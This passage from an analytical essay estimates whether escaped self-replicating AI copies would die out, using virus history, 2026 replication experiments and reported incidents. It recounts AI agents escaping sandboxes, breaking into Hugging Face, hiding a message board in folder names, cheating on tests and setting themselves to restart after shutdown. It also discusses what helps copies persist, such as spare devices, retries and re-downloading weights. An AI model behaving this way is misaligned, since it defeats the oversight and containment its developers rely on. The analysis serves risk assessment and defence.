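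Pairs of nearly identical viruses could also help. The IBM researchers generally counted two viruses as different if their code differed by at least several bytes, so their collection may have included pairs that copied themselves equally well. If both viruses in a pair were released under similar conditions, and one spread while the other vanished, luck would be a likely reason. Again, information about who released what, and where, is missing.

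Laboratory tests can settle only the extreme cases. A virus that can't copy itself on any ordinary computer has an R of zero. If a virus can copy itself, its R depends on how often people exchange disks and how soon they notice an infection, and a laboratory can't measure either.

In Virus Bulletin's data, the number of surviving viruses dropped sharply in the first two months, but this doesn't settle the question either. Chance extinction and an R below one would both produce this drop, because failed lines can look the same either way. The data also leave out viruses that nobody reported and those still circulating when the study ended.

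A virus could even seem extinct when it wasn't. When almost nobody reported the Cascade virus any more, the anti-virus developer Alan Solomon deliberately released a version of his product that couldn't remove it. Many reports followed. Users had been catching the virus all along but hadn't mentioned it because their software removed it.

One observation weakly suggests that R was low. Bontchev found that viruses hardly ever reached the WildList long after their discovery, or returned to it after removal. If many zoo viruses had failed only by chance, a few should have spread when someone released them again. But perhaps nobody re-released them, and Bontchev attributes the pattern at least partly to users reporting mainly new viruses.

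Groov.A came closest to providing the data needed for this test, because it reported its own copying and the network address of each infected machine. A failed virus with the same feature would have left a record of how far it spread before it died out. But Groov.A succeeded, and estimates of R from successful outbreaks are higher than R typically is.

### What has changed since the 1990s

Floppy-disk viruses could spread only as fast as people exchanged disks, and often took months or years to become common around the world. Viruses that spread by email removed that limit. *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Newman, Forrest and Balthrop, 2002) describes how these viruses found new victims in users' address books. Worms, which spread without anyone's help, were faster still. The Internet worm of 1988 reached systems around the world within hours. White notes that worms of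 this kind tended to come and go, because people eliminated them and then closed the route they had used. These worms died out after they had established, from shocks that affected many copies at once, rather than from early bad luck.

An AI agent that copies itself over a network is more like a worm than a floppy-disk virus, but it can do things that neither could. A floppy-disk virus could not control where its disk went next, and nothing tried to fix a copy that failed to run. An agent can look for a suitable machine, find out why an attempt failed and try another way. Even retrying alone can help a lot. If each attempt has an independent one-in-three chance of success, the chance that a copy leaves no successors falls from 67% with one attempt to 13% with five. The benefit is smaller if the same obstacle defeats every attempt.

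Adaptation could also protect an agent from the kind of change that ended Jerusalem's success. Jerusalem's code was fixed, so it could not adjust when Windows made infected machines unusable. An agent that noticed the problem might install itself differently. But the old viruses had the advantage of being tiny programs that could run on almost any PC of their day, while a capable AI model needs powerful hardware.

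The share of known viruses that never spread is therefore a poor guide to the chance that escaped AI copies would die out. It counts viruses that nobody released as well as failed introductions, and viruses are very different from AI copies. The record is more useful as a warning that a lack of reports is weak evidence that a new replicator has not spread. Tens of thousands of computers infected with Groov.A produced only two usable samples. Anti-virus programs now often report infections automatically, as Bontchev wanted, but they can report only what they recognise.

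## What experiments show about how AI copies reproduce

Records of old computer viruses can't supply an offspring distribution for AI copies, so an estimate has to start from laboratory experiments. Roughly,

R = attempts a copy makes before removal × chance that an attempt leaves a copy able to do the same.

Several experiments in 2026 measured the chance that each attempt to replicate would succeed. They did not measure how many attempts a copy would get in the outside world, because nobody was searching for copies as a real defender would.

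Two different things replicated in these experiments. In some, an agent copied a model's weights or its own software to another machine and started a new agent there. In others, an instruction passed from one AI agent to another through messages or shared documents. The instruction changes the behaviour of agents that other people are already running, without starting new models, so its hosts are agents rather than machines.

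### Early tests of separate skills

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), splits self-replication into tasks such as obtaining computing power and keeping access to a machine. AISI tested seven leading models and found that none could yet complete every task. It cautioned that a model that passed every task might still fail to replicate itself.

Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of passing within ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. If the tries are independent, an even chance over ten tries requires a success rate of only about 7% per try. At that rate, a model would get through four steps in a row about once in 50,000 attempts.

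In 2025 Pan and colleagues had a model called Qwen2.5-32B copy itself from start to finish, and it succeeded in 70% of trials. They gave it direct access to the target, so it didn't have to break in.

### What one attempt achieves

Air and colleagues added the break-in and ran more than 1,000 trials with several of Alibaba's Qwen models and with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows the results for five of these models. The first two columns of figures leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

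| Model | Took over the target | Left a working model there | Left a working model, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% | 72% |

Taking over a machine was often easier than getting a model running on it. Claude Opus 4 took over a machine in all 36 of its runs but left a working model in only two. Qwen3.6-27B copied its weights onto 27 machines but got them running on only 16.

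The samples are small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%), so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%.

A refusal affects R in the same way as any other failed attempt. How much refusals would matter depends on the prompt. Each copy passes its prompt on, so a wording that the model accepts might keep working in later generations, while one that it often refuses would make every descendant less likely to reproduce.

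Claude Opus 4.6's 81% is the rate at which it installed Qwen3.5-122B, not itself, because the agent had no access to Claude's own weights. The new copies would reproduce at Qwen's rate. Even if Claude were a very capable founder, the line could keep growing after Claude was gone only if Qwen's own R was above one.

These runs also counted as successes if the new model answered requests, whether or not it could make further copies. In a smaller set of runs, the agent also had to start the next attacker on the new machine. Qwen3.5-122B managed this in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16, both about 6%. At that rate, a copy would need to make more than 16 attempts for R to exceed one, compared with more than three at 33%. With only two successes, however, Qwen3.5-122B's true rate could be as low as 2% or as high as 20%.

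### Whether later copies do as well as the first

The basic calculation assumes the offspring distribution is the same in every generation. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate, excluding refusals, fell from 19% in the first generation to 9% in the second and 6% in the third. If each copy had one attempt, about one line in 900 would get through all three generations.

The copies weren't necessarily getting worse, because each generation faced a different target. The later copies took over their targets more often (94% and 96% of the time, compared with 64%). They did worse afterwards, when they had to transfer the model and start it.

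The chain that crossed four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes used the smaller Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers gave the first agent one prompt and let the chain run. Each copy had only one target, so it could leave at most one successor, and R could not have exceeded one however capable the model was. One chain is also too little data to estimate a success rate. At a 33% success rate per step, three steps in a row would succeed about 4% of the time.

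Later copies can also do better than early ones. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with small models on cheap devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when these models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

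If every copy made two attempts and setup were the only obstacle, that improvement would raise R from 0.9 to about 1.7. An analyst who measured only the first generation would wrongly conclude that the line would certainly die out. But the 84% is the best result from the later generations, and setup is only one of several steps.

### Copies spreading through a test network

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, let each copy attack many targets. In each of 15 runs, they released one agent into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and left it to spread for seven days. On average, the agent and its descendants started copies on 20.4 machines, over about five generations. They took about five days to reach half the network.

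Success depended heavily on the machine. The copies took over the easiest machine in all 15 attempts and the hardest in 1 of 54. Guan and colleagues give an overall success rate of 44%, but their counts for individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. The lower figure is more useful for estimating R because it gives full weight to the many failed attempts on hard machines. Once a copy controlled a machine, it started a new copy there 88% of the time. Multiplying 34% by 88% gives about 0.3 new copies per attempt.

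To estimate R, an analyst would have to count the successors of the earliest copies, before they began to run out of machines. That should be possible, because the paper includes family trees for all 15 runs. Averaging over a whole tree doesn't work because every new copy has exactly one parent, so any tree that starts from one agent averages less than one new copy per agent, however fast it grew. Here, 20.4 new copies from 21.4 agents (including the first) gives an average of 0.95.

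Nothing in the main runs removed copies, so early copies could keep trying to reproduce for days and the line had little chance of dying out. Another run, which the researchers left out of their results, gives some idea of what incomplete removal would do. They had mistakenly packaged the network's administrator passwords with the agent's files, and copies spread unusually fast. After 80 hours the researchers shut the copies down by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again.

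Stopping a copy may not remove it for good. In two runs, without being told to, a copy set up its machine to restart it if someone stopped it.

In the main runs, Guan and colleagues supplied all the copies with models from a shared pool of graphics processors outside the network, instead of having the copies run their own, so that they could run many tests at once. Each copy's requests passed back through its ancestors to the first machine, so disconnecting that machine would have cut every copy off from its model. The worm is designed to avoid this weakness by running models on several captured machines, but the main runs did not test that.

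In a separate test that did include the model, the researchers gave the agent full access to machines with graphics processors, so it didn't have to break in. It installed both the model and the agent software in 69% of 32 attempts, compared with 94% when it had to install only the agent software.

### Running a model on cheap devices

Only a small share of machines on the internet have a graphics processor powerful enough for these models, so the Anthropic researchers tested cheaper hardware. They split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory to run the model, but together they ran it slowly.

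Those 15 boxes count as one copy in an extinction estimate, and that copy could be fragile. If it needs every box, and each has an independent 1% chance of dropping out on any given day, the copy has a 14% chance of losing at least one box that day.

Another test used eight cloud computers made to behave like Android devices. An agent started on one of them and had to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Nolan reports that no other open model in the test completed every step.

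Smaller models could do many of the steps separately. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. But models with 30 billion parameters or fewer made mistakes when they had to combine the steps. The experiments showed that a small model can run on cheap devices and that a larger one can spread through a simulated network. They did not show that a small model can spread across cheap devices by itself. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

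They also expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. A doubling time doesn't determine R, because fast copying with fast removal can produce the same growth as slow copying with slow removal. Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days, and copies multiply and disappear at steady rates. R is about 12.6 if copies last 50 days on average but only about 1.2 if they last one day, and a line that starts from one copy is much more likely to die out in the second case.

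### Weak targets and orders to spread

Success rates outside the laboratory could be much lower. Air and colleagues gave each target one simple weakness and no defences, and told the agent which machine to attack. Every machine in the 33-machine network had at least one planted weakness and could reach all the others. None had antivirus software or an active firewall.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, made similar criticisms of the Anthropic tests. According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs were explicitly ordered to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Kurtzer called the experiment "engineered to succeed". These are good reasons not to treat four successes in five as a success rate against real devices, but they matter less to whether a model can set itself up on a device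 once it has access.

A success rate against suitable targets also leaves out the search for them. If one reachable machine in 100 had both a weakness the agent could use and enough computing power, a 33% success rate against suitable machines would become 0.33% per machine tried. A copy would then have to try about 300 machines to leave one successor on average. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this at scale.

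Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would probably look suspicious. If so, defenders might remove copies before they made many attempts to replicate. This concern applies most to the largest models. Qwen3.5-122B took up about 119 gigabytes, and the smaller Qwen models needed less. Large transfers are also routine on machines used for AI work, the kind a copy would need.

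The experiments measured whether a model can replicate when explicitly told to, so they miss another part of the offspring distribution, the copies that leave no successors because they never try. Air and colleagues note that the UK institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although other researchers had prompted attempts by putting models under pressure. Whether copies try without being told matters most for an agent that escapes by itself, because if a person launches an agent with orders to spread, each copy can pass those orders on.

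### Why newer models may do better

The 2026 success rates could also be too low for current models. Air and colleagues did not tune any open model or its software for replication, and they attribute many late failures to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of context. Models were also improving quickly. The success rate of Anthropic's Opus models rose from 6% to 81% between versions released in May 2025 and February 2026. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters went from 0% to 13% in one update without getting larger.

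The copies in the 33-machine network used an open model published in 2025. Guan and colleagues attribute most of the copies' failures to take over a machine to mistakes in the code the model wrote, rather than to a poor choice of approach. They expect such mistakes to become rarer as models get better at programming, which is a reason not to treat these success rates as an upper limit.

### Instructions that pass through shared documents

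*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) estimates both R and k for an instruction that spreads between AI assistants. The researchers simulated groups of people who each had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants never communicated directly, but they read and wrote documents that their users shared. The researchers planted an instruction in a document and counted an assistant as infected once it had saved the instruction's goal in its memory or copied it into a document. The chain of infection continued if that assistant later wrote a document that infected another assistant.

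The estimates come from 12 runs, each with 30 assistants and three planted documents. In the table, early R is how many others an assistant infected, on average, if it caught the instruction in the first 15 time steps. Later R is the same average for steps 16 to 30.

| Model | Early R | Later R | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
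| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| All four | 1.66 | – | 0.79 |

R fell mainly because the instruction ran out of uninfected assistants to spread to. The early figures come from only 19 to 30 assistants per model, so one assistant that infects many others can change them a lot. One Kimi-K2.6 assistant infected 19 others, and without it that model's early R would be about 1.4.

Across all 12 runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the infections. The 53% figure overstates the chance that a newly introduced copy would infect nobody, because it includes assistants infected late, which had little time left and few others to infect. Among those infected by step 30, 43% infected nobody.

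The pooled k of 0.79 seems to have the same problem. Of the 318 infected assistants, 286 did not start with a planted document, so the average number of onward infections was at most about 0.9. A negative binomial with that mean and a k of 0.79 predicts that 55% of infected assistants infect nobody, close to the observed 53%. With the early R of 1.66 and the same k, it predicts 41%. The early R is the better choice for a new introduction, but the k to use with it is uncertain.

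These runs can't show how often an introduction dies out by chance. The researchers designed them so that outbreaks would not die out, and nobody cleaned an infected assistant's memory. Some introductions did fail in smaller simulations, which had 3 to 12 assistants and one planted document. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the instruction infected at least one assistant in 80% of runs and went on to infect another in 57%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 100% and 93%. Some lines of infection stopped only because the simulation ended.

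An outside server also helped the instruction spread by putting a clean copy into each document that infected assistants sent it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a version without the server on another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That version infected a first assistant in 38% of runs, then a second in 30% and a third in 12%. When it failed to spread, the main cause was that assistants left the instruction out of the documents they wrote. Assistants at the first step omitted it from 32% of their documents, and those at the second and third steps omitted it from about 65%.

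The researchers had also searched for wording that spread well in each model, using 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The values of R therefore apply to instructions tuned to each model, and less carefully prepared instructions would probably spread less.

Documents could keep a line going after its assistants had stopped spreading it. One document was still infecting readers 41 steps after an assistant wrote it. Another line infected no assistants for 23 steps and then infected five more.

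### Instructions that pass through messages

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction that spreads between agents in shared chat channels. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source platform with more than 40,000 active installations. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, and the instruction passed along chains of up to five steps. Chains weakened mainly because models changed the text as they passed it on. OpenClaw's own isolation feature stopped the attack completely, but Zhang and colleagues found that almost no public configurations used effective controls.

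The 63% is a success rate per trial, and R also depends on how many uninfected agents each infected one meets. If each infected agent met two uninfected ones, R would be 1.26. In a busy group chat, R could be much higher, at least until most members were infected.

Even an R0 above one would not guarantee an outbreak. If every infected agent met exactly two others and each meeting had an independent 63% chance of passing on the instruction, a line that started from one agent would die out about 34% of the time. If the number of new infections per agent instead followed a geometric distribution with the same average of 1.26, the line would die out 79% of the time.

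## Estimating whether a handful of escaped AI copies would establish

Nobody has measured how many times an escaped AI copy would try to copy itself before someone removed it, so an estimate has to assume a number. The following calculation is illustrative, and useful mainly for finding out which unknowns change the answer most. Suppose five founders each run their own model on a machine outside the developer's control. Suppose also that a third of attempts to make another working copy succeed, as they did for the smaller Alibaba model, and that every copy gets the same number of attempts before defenders remove it.

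| Attempts per copy | R | One founder's line dies out | All five lines die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 43% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 22% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 3.33 | 2% | practically zero |

With three or fewer attempts per copy, extinction is certain however many founders there are, but with four, the lines of five founders all die out only 1.5% of the time. Even with two attempts per copy, five founders lead to an average of ten more copies before their lines end.

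The success rate matters just as much. Palisade Research, which ran the experiments with the Alibaba models, reports rates from 6% to 81%, depending on the model. At 81%, a copy needs two attempts for R to exceed one. At 6%, it needs 17, which raises R to only 1.02, and a group of five founders would still die out about four times in five.

With only 32 runs, a measured success rate of 6% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 2% to 20%. At 17 attempts per copy, that puts R between 0.3 and 3.4. Ten times as many runs with the same share of successes would still leave R between about 0.7 and 1.6.

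Assuming that every copy gets exactly four attempts understates the risk of extinction. If defenders find copies at a steady rate, some copies get no attempts and others get many. If the average is still four, R remains 1.33, but the chance that all five founders fail rises from 1.5% to 24%. If reproduction is so uneven that k is 0.1, the chance is 78%.

### When the founders share a fate

These figures still assume that the five lines fail independently. If there is a 50% chance that a common shock, such as a patch to the flaw all the copies exploit, removes every copy early on, five founders with four attempts per copy fail 51% of the time.

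Now suppose there is no shock, but the analyst doesn't know whether copies will get two attempts or four and considers both equally likely. The chance of failure is again 51%, because extinction is certain with two attempts and very unlikely with four.

| Founders | Four attempts, independent lines | 50% shock, or equal odds of two and four attempts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 72% | 86% |
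| 2 | 19% | 59% | 80% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 51% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 50% | 75% |
| 100 | practically zero | 50% | 75% |

In the last two columns, going from five founders to 100 lowers the chance of failure by less than one percentage point. Unless R is barely above one or there are only one or two founders, the chance of establishment is close to

(chance that R is above one) × (chance that no shock removes every copy).

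An analyst therefore gains little from working out whether five copies escaped or fifty, and much more from narrowing down those two probabilities.

### Breaking out without founding a population

The calculation starts with five founders already in place. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. To found a population, an agent would also have to get a model running on hardware its developer doesn't control, keep it running, and have that model do the same.

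Sourbut (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writing on 9 October that breaking in and breaking out had already happened but full escape was still hypothetical. No self-sustaining population of escaped AI copies was publicly known then, though a small one could have gone unnoticed, as many computer viruses did.

The best-documented breakout began at OpenAI in July 2026, during a test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents found flaws in a shared service for installing software and used it to reach the internet and leave each other messages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran code on dozens of its servers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face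 incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test, and some of its tasks may have had no known solution.

None of this was replication, because the agents did not set up new agents on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's technical report describes a script that agents ran there, which fetched new commands from a public dataset every five seconds. The models that wrote those commands were still running on OpenAI's hardware. OpenAI does not report that any model weights left the company, so there were apparently no working copies outside it.

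The number of agents also depended on OpenAI starting new runs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. More agents arrived when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, and activity wound down after many runs ended on 12 July.

Use of the message board did spread, however. One agent posted the first message on 8 July, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. The practice spread among agents that somebody else was running, as an instruction passed through shared documents does, and it lost its hosts when their runs ended.

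### How quickly the developer noticed and responded

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents earlier. An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped it detect the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, 12 days after the new message board began. If escaped copies had been doubling every three days, their number would have grown 16-fold in those 12 days.

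OpenAI has since found that monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But this safeguard works only while the developer is running the model, because the developer couldn't read the reasoning of a copy running on a stolen machine.

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could act on all the agents at once because it owned the hardware. It stopped the tests on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models and locked down the weights. Even so, on 29 July, nine days after the tests stopped, they found and shut down another version that was still in light use on the company's own computers. Finding every copy on other people's machines would be much harder.

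Other developers had breakouts too. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and at first found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* says that in UK AI Security Institute tests, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed Australian and US government databases. All these incidents became public before Sourbut described full escape as hypothetical.

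### Whether a lone copy is at a disadvantage

The illustrative estimate assumes that a copy does equally well alone or in a group. This is a reasonable assumption for software, because a running copy needs no mate and has everything required to make another copy except a suitable machine. Copies could still show an Allee effect if they depended on one another for hardware, money or knowledge.

Needing several devices per copy lowers R at every population size, not just in small populations, so it isn't an Allee effect. A model that needs 15 TV boxes can't run on 14, but assembling another set takes the same effort whether there is one copy or a hundred. If capturing each box took three attempts on average, a new copy would take 45 attempts, compared with three if one box were enough.

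Such a copy could also protect itself with just two spare boxes. If each box has a 1% chance of dropping out on any given day, the spares would cut the chance of having too few boxes that day from 14% to 0.06%, provided the software could move the work to the remaining boxes.

Pooling money is more likely to produce a true Allee effect. A lone copy that rents a server could lose it after a week of low income, whereas a group could cover the bill. Copies in a group could also reuse each other's solutions to problems that are hard only the first time, such as getting past an identity check. In one of its replication tests, AISI asks an agent to pass such a check with a generated selfie and a picture of a fake ID. However, a shared account would give defenders a way to cut off the whole group, and copies on stolen machines would have no rent to pay.

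The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence that agents can benefit from being numerous. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. A lone founder can't take such a risk without endangering its whole lineage. But those milestones involved cheating on a test, and single agents made some of the most important discoveries. One found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others to use.

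To see how much an Allee effect could matter, suppose R is 0.67 while fewer than five copies are running and 1.33 otherwise, and copies multiply and disappear at steady rates. One founder would then establish 3.5% of the time and five founders 46% of the time. If R were 1.33 at every size, the figures would be 25% and 76%. An effect this strong would make it worthwhile for defenders to cut communication between copies as well as remove them. The effect would offer less protection if many agents broke out together.

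### Why extinction may not be final

The branching equations assume that a line that reaches zero copies stays at zero, but anyone who still has the weights can restart a line of AI copies. Anyone can download the Alibaba models used in the replication experiments. Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI worm could download the weights again from a public hub, so it might not need to carry its model with it. Deleting the file from the hub would not remove the copies people had already saved.

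Each restart is a new introduction. If someone restarted a line once a month on average, and each attempt had a 5% chance of establishing, the first success would take 20 months on average. The chance of at least one success within five years would be about 95%. Defenders could lower the 5% by patching the flaws that earlier copies used, while better models or software could raise it.

Developers have more control over unreleased weights. After the July attack, OpenAI moved the saved versions of the model to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. If no copy has left the company, these measures can make extinction nearly permanent.

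Files other than weights can also help a later agent. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the software service. They used these to regain administrator access without repeating the original attack.

The agents' message board also came back after OpenAI removed it. The company took the software service offline on 5 July and cleared the board when it rebuilt the service. It restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board, this time putting their messages in folder names. OpenAI had trained these agents while the first board existed, which may have taught them to look for one.

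### How much comfort a failed escape gives

Suppose five founders escape and all their lines die out. What we can infer from this about the next escape depends on why they failed. If we were unsure only whether copies get two attempts or four, the failure raises the chance that they get two from 50% to 98.5%, and the next escape would almost certainly fail too.

If the only uncertainty was whether a shock would strike in time, the failure gives no such reassurance, because the next five founders would have the same 49% chance of establishing as the first five. Five escapes of this size in a row would all fail only about 3% of the time.

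Even the more reassuring case applies only to the same model under the same conditions. If a newer model succeeded in 81% of its attempts, two attempts per copy would give an R of 1.6. A newer model could therefore establish after a series of harmless escapes by older ones, even if defenders were no slower than before.

More breakouts seem likely. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments. Anthropic's review found about one incident per 47,000 runs, and at that rate a million runs would produce about 21. Most breakouts may have no chance of founding a population, because the agent never tries to move its weights. But if one breakout in fifty founded a lasting line, 35 breakouts would be enough for an even chance that at least one would do so.

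### The dispute over rogue populations

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this threat in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in 2024. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought it would probably be impractical for authorities to shut down stealthy clusters of rogue AI copies. But it gave low priority to a test threshold specific to this threat and focused instead on general abilities, such as adapting and working autonomously. Those abilities would also strongly affect R, so METR's choice doesn't imply that rogue copies would fail.

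METR has since run a pilot study of what agents could do inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, covering February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes the motive to training that rewards agents for solving problems aggressively. A rogue copy inside a company would have the weights and powerful hardware close at hand, so R could be high, but the company could shut down every copy at once if it noticed them.

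In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, warns that we are rapidly approaching the point where no one could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. If those copies failed independently, chance alone would almost never wipe them all out. The risk of extinction would be greater earlier, as the line grew from one copy to the first dozen or so. In the illustration with exactly four attempts per copy, a single founder has a 57% chance of establishing.

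The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly replies that the laboratory targets were "like soft jelly" and that even a medium level of monitoring could make the results look much less frightening. In the illustration, monitoring that cut a copy's attempts from four to two would make extinction certain. Ladish and O'Reilly could both be right about different machines, because a line of copies that dies out on well-monitored company networks might persist on home devices that nobody checks. Zhou and Freeman think a replicator on such devices would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off.

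The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports a different objection from critics of Zhou and Freeman's experiments, who say the tests did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. If escaped copies relied on a model running elsewhere, switching it off would stop them all. The objection would not apply to copies that ran their own models.

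Some sceptics reject the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the agent in the Hugging Face attack had done what it was asked and simply cheated. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that AI cannot take independent actions and that OpenAI doesn't appear to have restricted the agents in the September cases from accessing outside servers. That argument doesn't fit the July attack, in which the agents got around controls meant to isolate them.

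Others see the July attack as a serious warning. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls it the clearest warning shot so far that AI may be becoming catastrophically dangerous. One of the independent investigators, in a personal piece for Planned Obsolescence, thinks it could also be the last warning before something worse.

An AI copy, like an invading insect, can establish without malicious intent. *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) also compares AI to invasive species. A copy's goals still matter because they affect how often it tries to spread. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test might stop once it had the answer and make no further copies. But in the July attack, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering credentials and access for the group, while others refused to take part. Copies of one model may therefore differ in whether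 they try to spread.

### What an assessor should ask for

*RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, tests the separate skills that replication requires. Its results can't be converted into an R, because R also depends on defenders and on the machines the copies can reach. An assessor should also ask for the following measurements.

| Measurement | Why it matters | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
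| Attempts per copy before removal | It can decide whether R is above one | Have defenders with ordinary tools hunt copies in a closed network |
| New working copies per copy, including zeros | It gives R and k | Follow the earliest copies, and count a successor only if it can replicate too |
| Success on typical machines | Laboratory targets had planted weaknesses | Test replicas of machines chosen at random, not picked for being easy |
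| Success in groups of 1, 5 and 20 | It can reveal an Allee effect | Run each group with and without communication |
| Share of copies that one action would remove | It determines how much a common shock would do | Rehearse a patch, a scan and an account closure, and count the survivors |
| Attempts to spread without orders | Copies that never try leave no successors | Give agents impossible tasks, with the usual safeguards off |
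| Places where the weights are stored | It determines whether someone could restart the line | Audit every saved version, including those in light use |
| All breakouts, including harmless ones | It gives the number of introductions | Require developers to keep a complete log |

METR has already asked for part of the last item. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log cases in which agents clearly violate their developers' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. To help estimate the chance that escaped copies die out, the log should also record how many agents were running, whether any tried to copy their weights, and how long each lasted outside.

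Researchers could repeat the test on 33 virtual machines, with a team of defenders removing copies as they found them, to start measuring how many attempts a copy makes before it is removed.
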